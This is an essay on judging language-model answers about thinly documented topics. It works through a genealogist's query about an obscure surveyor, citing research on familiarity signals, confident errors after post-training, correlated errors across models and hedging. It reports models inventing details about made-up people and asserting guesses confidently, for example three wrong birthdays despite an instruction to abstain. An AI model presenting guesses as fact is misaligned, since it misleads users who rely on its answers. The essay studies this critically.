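Researchers can also look for cues inside a model by recording its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a question, before it produces the first word of its answer. Brzezinka did this for athletes, cities, writers and musicians, using 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented names in each category. A simple measure of the activations' concentration separated famous names from invented ones with an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00. It separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well.

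The models therefore responded differently to names that appeared often in their training data, but they hadn't necessarily learned the facts about those people. The smallest model answered correctly all five times for none of the 42 famous athletes, and the three larger models did so for only 2, 10 and 19. The marking was strict and could fail an answer just for being cut off, but under more lenient marking the totals were still only 6, 16, 24 and 33. For this reason, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) treats this kind of signal as a measure of familiarity rather than truth.

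Recognizing a name can make a model answer a question it should decline. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude about Michael Batkin, a person they had made up. Claude declined to answer, but when the researchers artificially activated signals of familiarity inside the model, it invented plausible details about him. A model could also invent a surveyor's birth year without interference if his name appears often in its training data but his birth year never does.

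A rare name can also activate a model's associations with a more famous one. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) gives the example of a prompt whose correct answer was Elon Ganor. Part of the description was that he had founded several technology companies, and the model's internal associations shifted towards Elon Musk. A listener might recognise an answer about Musk as wrong, but probably wouldn't notice if a model confused two equally obscure surveyors.

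### Two kinds of false answer

A model's activations may show more reliably whether it is recalling something than whether what it recalls is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this on base versions of Llama and Mistral with 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth.

For each wrong answer, researchers stopped the model from using the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If they changed a lot, the error came from something the model had learned about that person. For instance, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because so many texts mention him and the city together. If the predictions changed little, the answer was closer to a blind guess.

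Blind guesses made up 94% of Llama's answers about the least popular people, and errors from false associations only 1%. For the most popular people, 34% of answers were blind guesses and 14% were errors from false associations. The researchers' methods detected blind guesses well, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 for Llama, but reached only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors from false associations. Measuring agreement among repeated answers gave AUCs of about 0.84 for blind guesses and 0.62 for errors from false associations.

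This seems encouraging for rare topics, where nearly all the errors were the easier kind to detect. But the methods probably succeed partly by separating famous people from obscure ones. Wikipedia page views, which don't depend on the particular answer, separated blind guesses from right answers with an AUC of 0.87. A listener who already knows that the surveyor is obscure would gain less from the other methods than their scores suggest.

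Activations may still contain some information about truth. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) reports that right and wrong answers are separable inside a model, even when the context varies. Huang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on a Mistral model's activations to separate confident right answers from confident wrong ones, with an AUC of roughly 0.75 to 0.80. A developer could use such signals, but a person reading the answer can't see them.

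### Confident errors after post-training

The results from base models may not hold for chatbots. In a paper published in September 2026, Huang and colleagues compared five models before and after post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot. They used 22,267 short factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA and the rest from a trivia test. They counted an answer as confident if the model assigned its word fragments an average probability of at least 95%. The table shows how many confident answers were wrong.

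| Model | Before post-training | After post-training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 16 times |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10 times |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20 times |

The increases are large partly because confident errors started at less than 1% of all questions. They rose to between 2.5% and 9.3%. The models also became confident in many more of their right answers, so the number of confident errors alone doesn't show how much less useful their confidence became.

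The likelihood ratio measures how much a model's confidence should change a listener's belief in its answer. From the counts in the paper's main table, confidence of at least 95% had a ratio of about 22 to 45 before post-training and about 4 to 10 afterwards. These figures are rough, because another table in the paper gives different numbers of right answers. If an answer starts with a 40% chance of being true, a ratio of 22 raises that to 94%, but a ratio of 4 raises it only to 73%. The effect is probably weaker still within rare topics, because these ratios combine questions about famous and obscure subjects.

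The change came mostly from the training, not the chat format. Without that format, three post-trained models still made between 4 and 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions. One version of Llama made 63 confident errors as a base model, 258 after training on example replies, 621 after further training on people's preferences between replies, and 852 after a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

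Post-training also made it less useful to repeat a question. When the researchers asked again ten times, 68% of the confident errors came back as the same false answer, and the right answer appeared only about 7% of the time. They reported that the AUC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 in base models to 0.51 in post-trained ones. That low figure is hard to reconcile with Brzezinka's finding that the same method separated right from wrong answers in post-trained models with an AUC of up to 0.87. The 0.51 may mainly reflect confident answers, for which a similar test by Huang and colleagues gave 0.52 to 0.54. If so, asking again can still expose hesitant guesses, but a consistent answer from a chatbot is weaker evidence than one from a base model.

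Confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia articles had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. These subjects are obscure, but a model may have learned something about them. When a model was confidently wrong on the trivia test, which covers better-known facts, the right answer typically ranked fifth or sixth among the model's options for the first word fragment. On PopQA it typically ranked 16th for Qwen and 42nd for Mistral. The two tests ask different kinds of question, so popularity may not explain the whole difference. Still, the lower rankings on PopQA suggest that on rare topics the right answer is often so far from being chosen that asking again is unlikely to produce it.

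Telling a model to admit uncertainty didn't solve the problem. In one test, this instruction removed 5.6% of the confident errors but also about a third of the confident right answers. Taken at face value, those figures mean that a confident right answer was about six times as likely as a confident error to be replaced with "I don't know". For these answers, the hedge was therefore evidence that the model would otherwise have been right.

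The researchers tested five small models and none of the leading ones. Their standard prompts also asked for "only the entity name", which discouraged expressions of doubt. Gemini 4 Argon shows that a post-trained model can do better, but a listener can't assume that hers does unless she knows how it behaves. If it gives 1821 every time she asks about the surveyor, it may have learned the year from the parish history, or it may be repeating the same wrong guess.

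## What can a listener check outside the answer?

Since the model's answer alone can't settle when the surveyor was born, the genealogist has to look for evidence elsewhere. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considered how a novice can do this when two experts disagree and the novice knows too little about the subject to judge between them. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments the experts give
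- whether other experts agree with them
- how others rate their expertise, including degrees and other credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman's definition of an expert requires an extensive body of true beliefs and skill in applying them to new questions. DuVall argues that this definition doesn't fit language models well. But the list doesn't depend on the definition, so we can still ask which kinds of evidence help when the source is one AI model.

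Arguments are the least helpful thing for a listener to check. Goldman thinks that a novice who can't follow the evidence may still notice that one expert rebuts every objection and the other doesn't. But he warns that quick, smooth replies may show only that the speaker is polished, and a model's replies are quick and smooth on every topic. An argument is still useful if it contains something the listener can check for herself, such as a page reference.

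A source's interests also matter less with AI than with people. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A developer's interests might similarly bias what its model says about the developer's products. But nobody gains if the model gets the surveyor's birth year wrong. The danger there is ignorance, which a lack of bias doesn't rule out.

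Scores on tests such as AA-Omniscience serve as a model's credentials, but they cover only the kinds of questions that testers ask. The remaining checks are whether other sources agree with the answer and how often the model has been right before. Both can be strong evidence if the sources that agree are independent of one another and the model's track record comes from similar questions. Gathering this evidence takes time, so it helps to know first how likely the answer is to be wrong.

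### How well documented is the topic?

A listener can often look up roughly how much people have written about something, and for academic papers she can use the number of citations. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 papers in eight scientific fields. For each paper, they combined the real authors with the names the model gave, and measured the share of names that weren't on both lists. This error rate was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. The instructions asked for names and nothing else, which left little room for an answer like "I don't know". Even so, the gap is large enough to make a low citation count a useful warning.

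Wikipedia page views cover more subjects. Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, combine them with other measures that anyone can look up, such as an article's length and number of references. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested page views against the training text of OLMo, which its developers publish in full. For each of five types of item, including people, places and products, they took a larger sample and chose the 200 items that appeared least often in the text and the 200 that appeared most often.

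Across all the items, page views had an average correlation of 0.76 with how often the text mentioned each item. Among the rarest items, the correlation was 0.10. Leaving out the items in the middle probably raised the first figure, and any measure does worse within a narrow range. Still, page views can show that the surveyor is a rare topic, but not whether he is rarer than another obscure surveyor. When the researchers asked the larger OLMo model which of two items was more popular, it ranked rare items slightly better than page views did, with a correlation of 0.31.

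The number of search engine results is a worse guide. Zhong and colleagues got 49.3 million Google results for a paper with no citations, because its short title, "Is this tragic or comic", matched unrelated pages. A search for a surveyor with a common name would also match unrelated pages.

A famous subject can have obscure details. Robertson and colleagues point out that an album's artist is often better documented than its record label. When Cheang and colleagues asked a base version of Llama about people's families and dates of birth, it got 5% of the answers right for the least popular people and only 52% for the most popular. The listener should therefore ask how many people have written about the detail in question.

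Counting words can miss this distinction. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) found that how often a question's wording appeared in the training text only weakly predicted whether a small, older model would answer correctly (AUC of about 0.6). In medicine, *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.04) between how often a condition or treatment appeared in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries and how often models invented a code for it. This may be because doctors often write about common illnesses without recording their codes.

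### Testing the model on similar questions

The genealogist can also build a track record for the model on topics about as rare as hers. Goldman explains how a novice can do this without becoming an expert. In 2001 hardly anyone could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. The genealogist could ask the model when ten minor Portuguese map-makers were born, then order copies of their baptism records to check the answers.

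Ten right answers would be encouraging but not conclusive. A model that was right only 74% of the time would still get all ten right in one test out of 20. To rule out an accuracy below 95% with the same confidence, she would need 59 right answers in a row. The map-makers whose records she can find may also be better documented than the surveyor, so the model may be more accurate about them than about him.

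### Asking about something that doesn't exist

A quicker test is to ask for the birth year of a surveyor she has made up. She needs no records to check the answer, because any year the model gives is wrong.

In *PHANTOMBENCH* (June 2026), Jung and Gonen ran a large test of this kind. They created more than 60,000 names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of more than two trillion word fragments. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it was, and when and where it originated or took place. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked any response that didn't abstain as a hallucination.

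Six widely used models answered questions about the full set, and 15 others answered questions about parts of it. On the full set, hallucination rates ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B. The table shows how the rate varied with the question for a sample of about 1,000 invented technical terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
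| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |

GPT-OSS nearly always answered correctly that a term didn't exist when asked directly, but it usually made something up when the question assumed the term was real.

Jung and Gonen then compared the invented items with real ones. They counted a real item as rare if it appeared at most 15 times in the collection and as common if it appeared at least 500 times. They measured how often each of eight models abstained on each kind of question, for terms and names separately, which gave 64 combinations. Abstention on invented items correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare items, but at only 0.32 with abstention on common ones.

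So a model that makes up facts about imaginary things probably also answers questions about rare things when it should abstain. Jung and Gonen didn't study whether checking for this helps anyone decide what to believe, so using it as a personal test is an inference from their result. The genealogist could invent a surveyor with a plausible name and village, search to make sure nobody matches, and ask in a new conversation when he was born. Asking whether he existed would make the test too easy.

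She would learn more from a failure than from a pass. Suppose she thinks the model is equally likely to be a guesser or a careful model, and that a guesser gives a birth year for 70% of imaginary surveyors while a careful model does so for 5%. One invented birth year raises the probability that it is a guesser from 50% to 93%. One refusal lowers it only to 24%, though three refusals lower it to about 3%.

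Even a model that passes may be wrong about the real surveyor. The experiment with Michael Batkin suggested that a model may invent details when a name seems familiar, and a real name is more likely to seem familiar than an invented one. Web search can also make the test too easy. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with search often abstain on invented items, probably because the search finds nothing, but a search for a rare real item may find just enough to prompt a false answer. Some models also pass partly by abstaining more in general, as Llama 3.1 8B tended to do even on common items.

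Newer models may do better. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested 14 models and found that stronger ones were generally more likely to express uncertainty about invented things. But larger models aren't always more reliable. In Jung and Gonen's tests, the largest Qwen model hallucinated more than the next largest.

### Asking another model

A second model's agreement adds evidence only if that model is at least partly independent of the first. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. If the guru and 1,000 followers all say the same thing, a novice has no more evidence than if the guru had spoken alone.

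Goldman makes this precise with a likelihood ratio. When a second source agrees with the first, the odds that the first is right increase by a factor of

P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong)

A blind follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 for a follower who agrees 80% of the time in each case.

AI models share many errors, even though they don't simply copy one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

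Recent models still get many of the same questions wrong. *FinGREAT* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate at classifying 483 passages from financial documents. Of these, 43 were misclassified by at least one model and 27 by both, so each model made 35 errors. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only two or three. Some passages may simply have been ambiguous, which would also produce shared errors.

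Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the models was right on 98.4%, but a listener wouldn't have known which one to believe.

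Models can even agree about things that don't exist. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), one model wrote multiple-choice questions about concepts it had made up, and other models picked the "right" answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

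Even so, asking another model is often better than asking the same one again. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) found that comparing a model's answers with a second model's helped detect errors that asking the first model repeatedly didn't reveal, even when the second model was weaker. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement between models was also a good way to choose among one model's attempts at hard reasoning problems. On one benchmark, this method reached 56.7% accuracy, compared with 36.7% for choosing the model's own most frequent answer. That result may not carry over to the surveyor, because a model can't work out an arbitrary date by reasoning.

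How much the genealogist learns from a second model depends on how often it repeats the first one's mistakes. Suppose the first model's answer has a 40% chance of being true, and the second gives the same year 70% of the time when the first is right. If the second repeats a wrong year only 10% of the time, its agreement raises the chance to 82%. If it repeats a wrong year half the time, its agreement raises the chance only to 48%. She usually won't know which rate is closer to the real one. Most of these studies used tasks with a fixed set of options, and guesses at a birth year can vary more. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if the second model gives 1834 instead, at least one of them is wrong.

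### Opening the sources

When a model cites a source, the listener can open it and check whether it contains the claim, rather than relying on the model's word. In Magnus's example of the invented court cases, the lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether they were real could have looked them up in a legal database instead. A citation with an error may still refer to a real paper. Models often give the wrong authors for rarely cited papers, so it is worth searching for the title alone before concluding that a paper doesn't exist.

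If the model cites nothing, the listener has to find an independent source herself. Several websites that give 1821 may all have copied it from one family tree. Goldman makes the same point about rumours, which don't become more credible when more people repeat them. The parish register would be much stronger evidence, because whoever wrote the entry didn't rely on the model or the family tree.

An AI model may also have written some of the pages she finds. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) describes an online encyclopedia for which GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles from memory. The paper warns that an article's presence is not evidence that its subject exists. A search for outside evidence found nothing usable on the web, by strict standards, for 28.2% of what the paper calls "frontier" subjects. A claim without web evidence may still be true, but the listener can't confirm it online.

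### When is a check worth its cost?

Nobody has time to check everything, so the listener needs a rule. Let *t* be the chance that the answer is true, *c* the cost of a check, and *L* the loss from an error that she doesn't notice. If she uses the answer without checking, her expected loss is (1 − *t*)*L*. If she checks, and the check catches every error, she pays *c*. She should therefore check when

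*t* < 1 − *c*/*L*

With *c* at 5 and *L* at 100, the threshold for accepting an answer without checking it is 95%. An answer on a common topic with a 98% chance of being true meets that threshold, since the expected loss from not checking is 2. If an answer on a rare topic has a 40% chance of being true, the expected loss is 60, so it falls short. It would still fall short if a second model's agreement raised the chance to 82%.

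The line rises with the stakes and with the quality of the check. It is at 99.5% for a stonemason who would lose 1,000 by carving the wrong date, so even the 98% answer needs a check. If a check catches only half of all errors, *L* in the formula becomes *L*/2, and the line in the first example falls to 90%. The listener then has less reason to check, and she shouldn't treat an answer that passes as certain.

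Under this rule, looking up a topic's popularity can be worthwhile even though it doesn't confirm any answer. Suppose 90% of a listener's questions are on common topics, where 98% of answers are true, and 10% are on rare topics, where 40% of answers are true. If she can't tell which topics are rare, each answer has about a 92% chance of being true, so she should check them all at a cost of 5 each. If a lookup that costs 1 always identifies the rare topics, she can check only the answers on those. Her average cost per answer then falls from 5 to 3.3, including the lookups and the errors she misses on common topics.

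The formula compares checking an answer with using it unchecked, but the listener can also not use it. If the only copy of the parish register is in a distant archive, checking may be more trouble than the error would be. That isn't a reason to believe the answer. The genealogist can leave the birth year blank or record 1821 as unconfirmed.

### Why ask a chatbot at all?

Magnus thinks consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one. If a listener also consults more traditional sources, he asks, "why consult the chatbot at all?" And if she plans to consult only one source, he sees no reason to choose a chatbot when the internet offers many that are more trustworthy.

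The objection is strong when another source is just as quick. Anyone who intends to look up the Lisbon earthquake in an encyclopedia gains nothing by asking a chatbot for the date first. It is weaker when an answer is much easier to check than to find. Suppose the genealogist would need four hours to search the parish registers for the surveyor's baptism, but only ten minutes to check a single year. If the model has a one-in-three chance of being right, checking its answer first and searching the rest only if that fails takes 170 minutes on average, instead of 240. In general, if a full search costs *S*, asking first saves time whenever

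*t* > *c*/*S*

Here that means any answer with more than about a 4% chance of being true, which includes many that the listener shouldn't believe.

This reply assumes that people check. Magnus expects that they often won't, just as most people came to rely on the internet without comparing it with older media. The check also has to be one that a false answer would fail. If several men in the parish had the surveyor's name, an 1821 baptism entry could seem to confirm the model's answer even though the surveyor was a different man, born in 1834. The genealogist would need something else, such as his parents' names, to link the entry to him.

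## What should a model say when it is on weak ground?

The year "1821" is useful to the genealogist if she treats it as a lead and checks it against the parish register. She would be more likely to check it if the model had told her it was a guess. We think it is wrong for a person to pass off a guess as a fact, even if the guess turns out to be right.

### What speakers owe their listeners

A norm of assertion is a rule about when a person may assert something. Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that the basic norm is to assert something only if you know it. This would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair response to almost any assertion, even though the speaker never claimed to know. It would also explain why you could complain if I told you flatly that your lottery ticket had lost when I had only worked out the odds.

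Jennifer Lackey thinks this norm is too strict. On most views, the creationist teacher in her example doesn't know that evolution happened, but the teacher does nothing wrong by teaching it, because she has good evidence for it. Lackey's norm is roughly that you should assert only what it is reasonable for you to believe. Similarly, the philosopher Paul Grice held in his theory of conversation that speakers should not say what they believe to be false or what they lack adequate evidence for.

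If a model says flatly that the surveyor was born in 1821 when it has only produced a plausible year, it breaks both kinds of norm, because nothing it learned favours 1821 over 1822. The statement would still satisfy a norm that required only truth if he happened to be born that year, which is a good reason to require more than truth.

These norms apply to flat assertions. They allow a speaker to say "My guess is 1821", because that doesn't present the year as a fact. They also allow a less specific answer. In an example from Grice, someone planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The reply is vaguer than the traveller needs, and the natural explanation is that the speaker doesn't know which town.

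### Can a norm bind a model?

If Almotahari is right that current language models can't assert anything, a norm of assertion doesn't strictly apply to them. A model's answers might still meet Grice's standards, but Almotahari thinks a speaker who met them only by accident wouldn't be cooperating.

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research want AI systems to avoid false statements and be honest about the limits of their knowledge. They argue that a system that reliably does this does the same job as a truthful and humble person, whatever its internal states.

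Their view is more useful to a listener, who needs to know how far to trust an unhedged answer but doesn't need to settle whether it was really an assertion. But somebody has to be responsible for meeting the standard. Blaming the model achieves nothing, while the developer can retrain an overconfident model. The developer can't approve every sentence in advance, so it has to be responsible for ensuring that the model's unhedged answers on a given kind of topic are right often enough.

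### Why a warning on every answer doesn't help

If a developer tries to meet this obligation just by putting "AI can make mistakes" under every answer, listeners still can't tell which answers are wrong. The notice is true, but it appears under every answer, true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

A newcomer can still learn something about the model in general from the notice. The teenager who had never heard that AI could be wrong about surveyors would have a reason for doubt, but just as much reason to doubt the date of the Lisbon earthquake.

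That can make her confidence less accurate overall. Suppose the model from earlier, which is right 99% of the time on common topics and a third of the time on rare ones, gives 95 of every 100 answers on common topics. A user who is 96% confident in every answer is, on average, 6 percentage points away from the right level of confidence. If the notice lowers her confidence to 80% for every answer, she becomes 19 points too doubtful about the earthquake and is still 47 points too confident about the surveyor. Her average gap grows to 20 points.

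A fixed notice works better if it describes where the model is weak, for example "Often wrong about people few have written about", because the listener can compare it with her question. This helps the genealogist, who knows that the surveyor is obscure. It helps the novice less, because he can't tell whether the enzyme he is asking about is obscure. He needs a warning that appears with some answers and not others.

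### How sure is sure enough?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proposes a rule for when a model should answer. Each test question would state a confidence target, *t*. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

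*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* turns that condition into *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Both sides contain −*pt*, which cancels and leaves

*p* > *t*

So the penalty makes it worthwhile to answer only when the model's confidence is above the target. For a target of 90%, the penalty is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right then gains half a point on average (0.95 − 0.05 × 9). One with a 90% chance breaks even, and one with an 80% chance loses a full point. An answer about the surveyor with a one-in-three chance of being right would lose about 5.7 points. (For a target of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2.)

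Some exams for people have worked this way. The American SAT used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That corresponds to a target of 20%, the chance of guessing correctly. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, so its target is 50%.

The choice of target matters a lot on a rare topic. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions, and its best answer has a 95% chance of being right on 20 of them, a 60% chance on 30 and a 10% chance on the other 50. The table shows what happens if the model answers only when its confidence is above a given level.

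| Answers only above | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42 | 58 | 42 | −16 | −480 |
| 50% | 37 | 13 | 37 | 24 | −80 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 | 19 | 18 | 10 |

Raising the bar from 0% to 50% removes 45 wrong answers and only 5 right ones. Raising it again to 90% removes another 12 wrong answers but also 18 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on who is asking. A stonemason about to carve a date would want a bar well above 90%, while the genealogist, who can check a year in ten minutes, would rather see most of the guesses.

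Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does, but call this impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They propose instead that the question state a confidence target, which is how sure the model should be before it answers. One model could then be the best at every target, whereas a hidden target forces every model to trade right answers against wrong ones in some fixed way, so no fallible model is best for everyone. A listener can also include a confidence target when asking a model a question.

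The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, it loses an average of 3 points per answer under the 90% target. The model also has to follow the instruction. In May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers therefore suggest testing a model at several targets and comparing how often it is right and wrong at each.

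### What to say below the target

Abstaining is the clearest response when a model falls short of the target on a question, but it discards any partial information the model has. A genealogist who hears "I don't know" loses a lead that she could have checked. She also can't tell whether the records lack the answer or the model hasn't learned what they contain.

A verbal hedge still gives the listener a lead, but the same phrase can signal very different odds of a true answer on different topics. The model in the earlier example hedged on 60% of its false answers and 10% of its true ones. If it does this on every topic, then on a common topic where 95% of its answers are true, 76% of the hedged ones are true. On a rare topic where 40% of its answers are true, only 10% of the hedged ones are. A listener who learns from famous events that "I'm not sure, but" usually comes before a right answer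 will put too much trust in a hedged answer about the surveyor.

A percentage avoids this ambiguity if it is accurate, but the percentages models give often aren't. Percentages can also sound absurd, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of a model that says it is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. And a single percentage can't cover a long answer whose claims differ in how likely they are to be true.

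The model could instead say that the topic is thinly documented: "Very little has been written about this man, so the year may be wrong." This gives the listener a reason for doubt that also applies to her next question, about his parents or his marriage. It would also solve the novice's problem with the enzyme. A developer may find it easier to get right than a percentage, since the activations of the models Brzezinka tested separated famous names from obscure ones almost perfectly. But if the model adds the remark to everything it says about minor surveyors, it becomes a blanket warning, and someone who already knew the man was obscure would learn nothing from it about whether 1821 is right.

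The last option, Grice's, is to make a vaguer claim. Suppose the model knows only that the surveyor was born within a certain 40-year period, with every year equally likely. Any single year in that period has a 2.5% chance of being right, but a range of 36 years has a 90% chance. Kalai and colleagues similarly contrast a bluff such as "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", and say that a model should look for the most useful response that still meets the confidence target.

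These options work best together. The model might reply: "Little has been written about him. He was probably born between 1800 and 1835, and 1821 would only be a guess." The range meets a 90% target, the guess is labelled as one, and the genealogist still has a year to try first. This takes about two dozen words, which is reasonable for one date. If the model were describing a river and making 30 claims, it would be better to leave out most of the weak ones.

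### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, came out in May 2024. It ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but to decide whether to answer, a model also needs a measure of how much worse each outcome is than the one before.

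In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells its models that, by default, they should not mislead people, whether through false statements or by deliberately withholding information that would change people's understanding. They should also clarify uncertainty when necessary and be forthright about their knowledge and confidence, especially where "a reasonable user might find" something surprising or consequential. Most users would be surprised to learn that a precise birth year was a guess, so this rule seems to call for a hedge about the surveyor. But explicit instructions can override the rule, including those from a company that builds an app on the model, so a listener who uses such an app can't assume that the default still applies.

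OpenAI updated the document again in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The second change matters for questions about people who never existed, since asking when an invented surveyor was born presupposes that he existed.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), which the company uses in training Claude. It asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its own confidence, but also counts needless caveats as a failing. The reason it gives for emphasizing honesty, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, is that as AI becomes more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what it tells them about the world and about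 itself.

Both companies therefore want their models to express doubt when it is warranted and not otherwise. Words like "calibrated" and "when necessary" don't specify how likely an answer must be to be correct before a model may give it without a hedge.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a target and doesn't claim that OpenAI's models already meet it. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, still guesses often on the AA-Omniscience test, although models taking it are told to be clear when they don't know.

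### How people respond to hedged answers

A hedge is useful only if people act on it. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, and most of them could see answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but", participants had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. They also got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

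In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues described earlier, people judged answers better when the strength of the wording matched the probability the model had computed. A model's answer can also show doubt about individual claims. In experiments that Spatharioti and colleagues published in 2025, people comparing products with an AI search tool relied on it too much when it made mistakes. When the researchers used colours to highlight the claims in which the model had less confidence, people noticed many more errors and made better decisions. Highlighting may suit long answers better than hedging, since it adds no words.

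An AI's expressed doubt can also affect how sure people are of themselves. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a study from November, trained people's own probability judgements. The AI, an image classifier rather than a chatbot, stayed the same throughout. The 300 participants, all novices, estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells, seeing the correct answer after each one, and then another 100, seeing the AI's prediction after each one. Finally, they took a test with no feedback and no AI.

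Everyone saw predictions from the same model, which was about 94% accurate, in one of three forms. The first group saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model because it had learned from human probability judgements. The second group saw probabilities that the researchers had made much more extreme to match the model's accuracy. The third group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

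Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. The typical gap between the probabilities they gave and how often the cells really were blasts fell from about 25 percentage points to 20, while it hardly changed in the other two groups. All three groups became 3 or 4 points more accurate at classifying cells, with no clear difference between them.

The first group had learned to be less certain in general, but the researchers found no sign that they had learned which cells to be less certain about. General caution helped because the participants had started out overconfident. Nearly half of their first estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%, although they classified only about 70% of the cells correctly.

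Someone using a source with uneven reliability needs to learn where to be doubtful, and these participants didn't. The study also measured people's confidence in their own judgements, not their trust in the AI's, and it used one kind of image in a single session. It is therefore weak evidence that chatbots should understate their confidence. The researchers say their result doesn't justify secretly misreporting a model's uncertainty. They would keep the accurate figure available and openly label any version adjusted for teaching.

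A display that teaches people well may still be poor for making decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues found in 2022 that people can make more accurate decisions with an AI's help when the AI appears more certain, because they trust it more. That extra trust makes sense if the AI is nearly always right, but on rare topics it would go to wrong answers.

### The price of caution

Any target that removes wrong answers will also remove some right ones. Simply telling a model to admit uncertainty can remove far more right answers than wrong ones, as it did in the test by Huang and colleagues. Having the model give its answer but label it as a guess avoids much of this loss, if people notice the label.

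People may stop noticing hedges if they are too frequent. Suppose a developer makes the model in the earlier example more cautious, so that it hedges on 95% of its false answers and 70% of its true ones. On a common topic where 95% of its answers are true, it now hedges 71% of the time. Since 93% of those hedged answers are true, most people would soon learn to ignore the hedges.

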